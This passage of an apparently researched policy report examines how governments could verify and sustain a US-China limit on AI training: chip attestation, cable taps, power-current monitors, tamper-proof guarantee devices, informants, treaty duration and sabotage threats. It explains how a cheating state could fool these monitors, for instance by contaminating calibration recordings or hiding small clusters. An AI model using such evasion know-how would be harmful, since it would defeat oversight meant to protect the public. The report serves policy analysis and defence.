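| On-site inspections | Missing, extra or rewired chips | The site's layout and security | Use an undeclared site | Possible now, with consent |
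| Whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about | Whatever the informant passes on | Employ few people and watch them | Possible fairly soon |
| Interviews | Accounts that don't match | Employees' technical knowledge | Coach or threaten the employees | Possible fairly soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Whatever the spies find | Concealment and counter-espionage | In use |

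Baker and colleagues think that each of their six layers could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and that together the layers would cover each other's failures. But they also say that a cheater could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

### Reading the chip and its cables

Some security features already exist because customers want them. Secure boot lets a chip start only with software that carries an approved digital signature. Confidential computing seals off a job so that the data centre's owner can't read it, and the chip can sign a statement about the software it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a developer might use such a statement to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. It also cites an assessment that detailed checks of this kind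 aren't yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. Each government would also have to trust the other side's designers, because a company that builds a security feature can also build in a way to bypass it.

A network tap can check an AI cluster's work without relying on trust in the AI chips. It copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables leading out of a cluster. Glass splitters would divide the light in the optical fibres, so neither side would need to trust a processor to make the copy. The device would also change the timing of messages and clean their headers, where a cheat could otherwise hide information. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), estimates that developing a demonstration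 device would cost about as much as a small team, which is very little compared with the cost of a data centre.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips could also make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Suppose the outside link carries 100 megabits a second. Sending users 10,000 words of answers a second would take about half a percent of that capacity. But if the group were training a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of updates might be 200 gigabytes and take more than four hours to send, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

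Inspectors could check these links by looking at the cables and switches, without reading any code. Someone trying to cheat could compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would need a wide margin. Slow links also wouldn't stop each group from training by itself. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips would take 62 years to complete a 10²⁶ run but only about seven and a half months to complete a 10²⁴ run.

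### What a power cable gives away

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of that year. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded the electric current for 23.4 hours. A program trained to recognize permitted work, which here meant answering prompts or sitting idle, raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. It typically raised the alarm after three seconds, and it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

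In two other 2026 tests that Kimpson describes, programs learned from examples to recognise AI training. They reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but in one test detection fell to 43 percent when the training was disguised in a way the program hadn't seen. Kimpson's monitor avoids this problem because disguised training has to look like the permitted work to escape detection, not just different from ordinary training.

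The monitor's alarm level is set using recordings of permitted work. Inspectors have to make these recordings on the operator's own chips, so the operator could contaminate them. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of disguised training altogether. It still caught undisguised training more than 99 percent of the time, so an inspector who tested it on an ordinary training run would have thought it was working.

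The test also used only one chip and a tiny model of 168 million weights, and it included no opponent who adjusted disguises to beat the detector. If each of 32,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 3,600 an hour. A large forbidden run would still stand out, because it would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once for weeks. A run on 320 chips would be harder to distinguish from the false alarms. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a test in a working commercial data centre.

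### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious technical idea is to attach a monitoring device to every AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called a flexHEG, which combines a "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip with a secure enclosure that protects the processor and chip from tampering. The guarantees are flexible because governments could agree on new rules later and install them as software.

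To enforce a cap on training, each guarantee processor could count the operations its chip performs and exchange signed totals with the processors on connected chips. When the total for one job approached the limit, the processors would stop the chips from exchanging data unless the job had a licence. Each processor could also save snapshots of its chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. The other government would learn that the rule had been followed but wouldn't see the model, which is close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

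A more secure version would take longer to deploy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares designs ranging from software changes to custom hardware, and its strongest design puts the guarantee processor directly in the path of the AI chip's data. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could go from design to testing in less than two years and then be added to existing chips. No finished device appears to be public, but their estimate assumed that governments badly wanted an agreement, and no government has yet acted that way.

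Rivals would also have to believe that the device contained no back door. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest three ways to build that trust. Experts from both sides could examine an existing design, though they might miss a subtle flaw. They could design a new one together and make each side justify every choice. Or each country could supply its own guarantee processor for every chip, and the device would shut down if the two processors gave different results, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other.

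Even well-designed devices can be compromised during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If a state secretly added 1,000 altered devices to the supply, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With the 320 devices needed for a 10²⁴ run, the chance falls to 27 percent, and with 32,000 it is almost 100 percent. Sampling is therefore another check that works much better for a high limit than for a low one.

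FlexHEGs don't cover the millions of chips that lack them. A device that can stop a chip could also be used against the country that owns the chip, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any stoppage. China has already summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip with far simpler controls, and it would probably want a large part in designing the device before allowing it into Chinese data centres.

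### Informants, interviews and spies

People who work on a secret project can reveal it even if no sensor is near enough to detect it. Suppose each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year. With 100 people, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, and with 20 people it is 33 percent. A programme to protect and reward informants needs no new technology.

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which took fourteen years to expose despite its size, suggests that 2 percent may be far too optimistic. Many employees didn't know its full purpose, and those who did had good reason to be afraid. Baker and colleagues accept that the value of informants depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, but employees who expect punishment can rehearse their answers.

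Intelligence agencies already look for hidden sites, which they can do without anyone's permission. Their findings are harder to use, because a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source. The accused state can then deny the violation, as Russia did for years over its 9M729 missile.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The lowest of the four proposed limits comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. Many AI researchers consider that outcome much less likely. The draft is useful here even for readers who disagree, because it shows what a very strict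 limit would require:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100-class chips together | Allowed only in monitored sites |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Banned |
| Use of existing models | Allowed |

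Some models that anyone can already download were trained with more computing power than the ceiling allows. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

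Countries would enforce the limit mainly by finding their AI chips, moving them into monitored sites and tracking every new one. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would not affect individuals and small laboratories. By the earlier arithmetic, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a state could break the ban in 90 days by linking twenty such groups. These could be hard for inspectors to find, because each group needs only about as much power as a handful of households use at peak times, and the hardware could sit in a few cabinets in a back room.

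Better algorithms let smaller training runs reach the same abilities, so a fixed cap on training would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that improves general AI systems, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, informants and intelligence.

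The United States and China would lead an executive council and keep their own means of checking each other. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them, and might face sanctions. If those measures failed, members could act to disrupt a project to build superintelligence. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had shown over several years that they could make such systems safe. Scher and colleagues admit that no government has the political will for this and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

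### Secret sites, cheap research and spying

The most obvious objection is that a state would hide a data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, and that governments should act before anyone builds them. They propose searching with several methods at once, including checks of supply records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

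Some of the researchers who proposed a global pause in October 2026 give a different reply in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They argue that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond the current frontier, and would have to persuade everyone that the chips were doing profitable work for customers. This is a good argument for a limit near the current frontier, but a weak one for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cheat could break with a few hundred chips.

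Research that needs little computing power is even harder to police. A mathematician can improve an algorithm on paper and test it on a small machine. The draft agreement requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, and 16 chips could finish one of that size in 18 days. Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors would check every medium-sized run for new methods, as evidence of forbidden research. But these checks would catch only people who used their discovery at an approved site. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would fail if someone found a different approach to AI that needed far less computing power.

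Inspections could also serve as cover for spying, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies here too. The draft lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. Baker and colleagues propose to limit the risk by monitoring only work that uses thousands of chips for months, letting both sides examine the instruments, and analysing the data without revealing it. Managed access in chemical plants follows a similar principle. But the instruments that would reveal the least information are also the furthest from being ready. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart say, but relying on it would expose the most information in the agreement's first years, when the two governments would trust each other least.

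Even perfect monitoring would not stop a state from breaking the agreement openly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 320,000 chips and ran all the chips together at the assumed speed, it could finish a 10²⁶ run in nine days and a 10²⁴ run in just over two hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Destroying the chips would remove it, and a country might then need a decade to rebuild, but the world would also lose the AI services it already uses. Their proposal instead keeps the chips and relies on members' willingness to act quickly, so a government deciding whether to sign would have to consider what a rival could do with a nine-day head start.

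### What could governments use today?

For now, the surest way to show that a data centre isn't training AI models is to turn it off. An inspector can check the power supply without knowing anything about the code. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, writes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification would let them reopen. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

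The October proposal for a "hardwired pause" would avoid the problem by changing what factories make. They would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead produce chips that can only run finished ones, as two of the researchers who proposed it explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Inspectors would then have much less to check inside each data centre. But the old chips would remain dangerous until governments had collected them, and the pause would allow almost no frontier training, even if it were safe. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into this approach. Checking that a training run stays within a limit is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

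In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes starting with companies instead of states. Companies would regularly report how much of their computing power goes to research on new abilities, to safety work and to customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. No rival state would have to agree first. The audits would test the verification instruments at cooperative sites, but a company that volunteers for an audit is much easier to check than a state trying to hide a training run.

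Few people are building these tools. A workshop in May brought together just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology. American and Chinese researchers now do some of this work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other authors published on 24 November, calls for more testing and for talks with governments and industry about what both countries could accept.

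The two governments could begin with their own version of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would set aside one data centre with no secret work in it and run a mixture of training and ordinary jobs there, while teams from both countries tried to identify the training jobs. Both governments would learn whether a method that works on one chip also works on thousands, without having to accept a limit on training.

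## What makes an agreement last?

Even if inspectors could check a limit on AI training, the limit would last only as long as both governments preferred it to no limit. Reaching an agreement and keeping it are separate problems, and what helps with one can make the other worse. For example, vague terms make a deal easier to sign but also easier to abandon.

### Is good compliance good news?

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that states usually keep their agreements even when nobody threatens to punish them. They blamed most lapses on unclear wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and recommended consultation and technical help instead of sanctions.

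Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the record of compliance but argue that it may reflect which treaties states choose to sign. They imagine a school board member who favours cutting orchestra rehearsals. Her district has made the cut, and she hears no more wrong notes there than in a district that hasn't, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that are easier to keep, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break.

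Deeper treaties are harder to keep. A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and could agree to cut them. A 5 percent cut holds if a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for two periods. Bigger cuts make cheating more profitable, so they need longer punishments. For cuts above about 37 percent, even a permanent end to cooperation isn't enough to deter cheating.

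The arms control record mostly fits. SALT II would have let each superpower increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members violated it many times. Japan, for example, built a cruiser 20 percent bigger than it had announced. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper cuts to trade barriers. Before the WTO, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. Now WTO members can block a ruling only if they all agree to. This evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

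The US-China incident channel is very shallow by this measure. Neither government promised to send a warning, so both could comply for ten years without sending one. A better test would be how often each side reports an incident that the other didn't already know about.

### Why patient states bargain harder

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, then have to enforce the one they choose. Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, as in the repeated game described earlier, but harder to reach, since a state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones.

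Suppose two states can choose between two permanent agreements. Each agreement is worth 4 a period to one state and 2 to the other, and having no agreement is worth 1 to each. If a state knew that its rival would eventually give way, it could work out how long to wait for the better terms:

| Discount factor | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.9 | 10 periods |
| 0.99 | 109 periods |

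If each state holds out for the version it prefers, they can go without an agreement for a long time, even though either version would benefit both. The state that suffers less from the delay can hold out longer and tends to get its way.

World trade talks have followed this pattern. In the round that ended in 1967, the key concessions came just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and Europe let such a deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

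The incident channel committed each side to so little that its terms weren't worth disputing. A cap on training would give the two governments plenty to dispute, such as its level, the models it covered and who inspected whom. If talks on a cap ever stall, the reason may be these disputes rather than fear of cheating. Fear of cheating could still explain why no talks have begun, because states have little reason to bargain over a deal they expect to be unenforceable.

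### Why a short agreement can be a serious one

Governments usually limit how long their agreements last. Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, and *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that the typical one has a fixed term. Among economic agreements, the share is over 80 percent. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) adds that 70 percent of the sample let a state withdraw and 19 percent let it suspend its obligations temporarily. Only 13 agreements had no fixed term and neither kind of clause.

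*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) uses the 1962 International Coffee Agreement to explain how short agreements can sustain long cooperation. The agreement propped up the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their own production to grow, so a permanent division would have been almost impossible to negotiate. The exporters could accept a temporary one because they knew they would bargain again. They kept cooperating through a series of short agreements, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

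A fixed term also makes holding out less attractive. In the example above, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait up to ten periods for better permanent terms. If the terms expired five periods from now, regardless of when the states signed, it would wait only three.

A fixed term suits states that expect to go on dealing with each other, as Washington and Beijing surely do. If both states know that an agreement will end for good on a set date, nobody can punish a violation in the final period, so a selfish state will cheat then. Its rival expects this and cheats one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every period before that. Cooperation can survive if the states will probably renew the agreement. With the payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement that comes up for renewal every period holds if the chance of renewal is at least 56 percent each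 time.

AI agreements also need a way to loosen a limit that has served its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which it would end because it had succeeded. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when training could safely resume. He admits that developers who expected the limit to lapse would use that period to prepare for a burst of training.

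### How fast would a training limit wear out?

How long a cap set in FLOP would last depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate of about threefold improvement a year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years.

Recent estimates vary enormously. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range from 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets anything from 2 to 400 times by one method, with a median of about 10, and warns that the method is quite unreliable. The table shows how much computing power the same ability would take:

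| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

At the chip speed assumed earlier, by the third year the run would need about 1,200 chips for 90 days at the threefold rate, or about 32 chips at the tenfold rate. At the highest rate, one chip could do it in two weeks. Satellites may miss the site if the run uses less than about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would shrink to that size in 13 months at the threefold rate and in under four months at the highest.

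AI algorithms probably improve less steadily than average rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gains also depended on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but for very small training runs it might have been only 20-fold. An agreed limit could therefore work for several years and then become obsolete within months. A state training in secret on few chips might also benefit less from new methods than a large developer would, if the pattern holds for runs of the size that matters.

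Governments could set the cap well below the level they consider dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly to allow for better algorithms. If models became dangerous at 10²⁶, that hundredfold margin would last about four years at the threefold rate, two years at the tenfold rate and 13 months at the highest rate. Barnett, who works at the same institute, thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research too. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make researchers forget a method.

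Lowering a cap also reopens the bargaining. Each reduction affects more companies and requires inspectors to watch smaller sites, so a government that accepted the first limit might well refuse a lower one.

### Does a narrow lead rule out limits?

According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. A stronger claim would be that China can't accept any limit on training while the US lead is so narrow, because the limit might keep it in second place.

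Which state has more reason to refuse a cap depends on what the cap limits. Finke, who puts the American lead at about seven months, points out that developers under a cap on computing power could still improve their data and methods. An equal cap would take away much of the American advantage in chips and leave Chinese researchers free to compete on ideas, so Washington might have more reason to refuse than Beijing.

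A narrow lead makes small violations more valuable. If methods improve threefold a year, a seven-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.9 times as much computing power. The side that is behind could catch up by secretly using twice the computing power the cap allows, and measuring instruments would have to be fairly precise to detect that.

Expectations about the future also affect which terms each side wants. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up opportunities if it accepts terms that are hard to leave. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up, they should prefer short terms and easy exits, like the African coffee growers. If American leaders expect to pull further ahead, they should want to wait. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, saw little need to settle because he thought the Soviet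 economy couldn't keep up with American arms production indefinitely. When both sides expect their position to improve, neither has much reason to compromise now.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), supporters of a race see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work.) The main reply, which the paper makes, is that racing changes the payoffs because it makes catastrophes more likely for everyone, including the winner.

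To see what difference this makes, suppose that one state racing adds a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe and that two states racing add 15 percent. The catastrophe would cost each state 20. The table shows one state's payoffs, using Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the ordinary race:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary race: race | 4 | 2 |
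| With shared danger: hold back | 3 | −2 |
| With shared danger: race | 2 | −1 |

The shared danger means a state does better to match its rival, whether that is holding back or racing. Holding back is worthwhile for a state that thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. The danger also makes verification easier to accept, because a state wants to prove its restraint and doesn't want to cheat a rival that is also holding back.

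The reply works only if both governments believe in the danger. In this example, a leader who thought that one racer added less than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would face the prisoner's dilemma again. Belief in the danger could also fade after a few years without an accident, and the agreement could fade with it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic early goal for the US-China dialogue was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. A limit on training would need some shared view of those risks to survive.

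### Promises that depend on two leaders

The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in a television interview rests on the word of two presidents. A successor to either could say it never existed or meant something narrower. A written treaty is harder to escape. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it.

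In the United States a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which never voted on SALT II. Presidents can avoid that vote with an executive agreement or a political commitment, as Barack Obama did for the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, but Donald Trump left that deal in 2018. Presidents can also abandon treaties that the Senate has approved, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty.

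The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that treaties outlast executive agreements and took this as a sign of stronger commitment. Koremenos objects that many executive agreements were meant to be short-term. She also notes that some permanent treaties last because they require very little. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about compliance. A detailed two-year AI agreement might restrain developers more than a permanent declaration.

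Trump leaves office in January 2029, so any agreement that depends on him can last only about two years. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) shows that the prospect of a new government can help negotiations or wreck them. Beijing might settle early if it expected a more hostile successor, or wait if it expected a friendlier one.

Companies can weaken an agreement even if the government stays the same. Barnett writes that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI because, among other reasons, AI companies have influence and society increasingly depends on their products, though he thinks governments could reverse the companies' influence. Finke expects developers to work hard to meet whatever condition would lift a limit, whether or not the danger had passed. If the condition were a score on a safety test, for instance, they would train models to pass it. Others might lobby to keep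 the limit after it was no longer needed, perhaps because it held back a competitor.

### What can the injured side do?

Downs and colleagues argue that a penalty deters cheating only if it takes away at least as much as the violator could gain, whether or not it matches the harm to the victim. The WTO's penalties are proportionate to the harm, so they wouldn't deter a secret training run.

| Response | Where it works best | Main weakness |
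|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Exchanges that both sides value | Comes too late after a breakout |
| Trade penalties | Small, repeated or disputed violations | Slow, and costly to the side that imposes them |
| Sabotage | A large project at a known site, before it finishes | May hit an innocent site or start a war |

The simplest response to a violation is to stop complying too. If China stopped sharing test methods, the United States could stop as well and lose little. This makes less sense for a channel used to warn of AI incidents, because a government that stopped sending warnings might also stop receiving them. Under a cap on training, the other side could respond to a violation by exceeding the cap too, but a violator with enough chips might finish its model in days.

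Trade penalties would also be too slow for that, and governments don't always impose them, as the Phase One deal showed. They are better suited to a violation that continues for months.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a much harsher deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs or attacking a data centre's power and cooling, and if necessary by bombing the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought states were already in this position, and wanted to make it more stable by moving data centres away from cities and making clear which acts would provoke which response.

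An advantage of sabotage is that it removes the gain from building a model. A state that expected to lose its data centre before the model was ready would have little reason to start. The threat of sabotage also requires no treaty and little trust.

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between sabotaging a rival's AI development and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur would have to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate of the rival's progress. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem, because a state could miss a breakthrough or mistake harmless work for one. An attack might also fail if the developer had already copied the model elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are open to carefully designed deterrence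 but count preventive war among the catastrophes that a race could cause.

The threat would also make inspections harder to accept. Inspectors need a list of data centres to verify a cap, but a rival could use the same list to choose targets. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to leave some sites off the list. Better algorithms would weaken the threat in the same way as they weaken the cap, since a rival can't bomb a training run on 1,200 chips if it hasn't found the run.

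### Terms that can bend

Careful drafting can reduce some of these pressures. The two governments could agree to review a compute threshold every six months, and sooner if either side showed that a new method had made it obsolete. The review needs a default, because otherwise either side could block a change by refusing to agree. The threshold might fall on a set schedule unless both governments voted to stop it, much as a WTO ruling stands unless every member rejects it. A government that strongly disliked the lower threshold could still leave the agreement, so each reduction would have to be small.

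An escape clause could let a state suspend its commitments after an outside surprise, such as a third country training above the limit. Using the clause should carry a penalty, as Rosendorff and Milner argued for trade agreements in *The optimal design of international trade institutions*. In an AI agreement, the penalty might be extra inspections during the suspension, which would discourage a government from inventing an emergency.

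Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. The notice would let the other side prepare, but it protects only against a government that leaves lawfully, since one willing to expel the inspectors won't wait four months.

Keeping provisions separable would also help, so that a dispute over a training run doesn't stop the incident channel when both governments need it more. Separation weakens deterrence, because a state that breaks one provision no longer risks losing the others, so it suits provisions that each side would keep for its own reasons.

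A technical body that keeps meeting during disputes could handle many smaller problems. The 1972 missile agreements had one, the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private. In the 1970s the Soviet side complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view of its satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted at the commission that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers, and they finished within months. The commission kept meeting in the early 1980s after the Soviet Union walked out of the main arms talks. It couldn't settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which needed a decision from the two countries' leaders.
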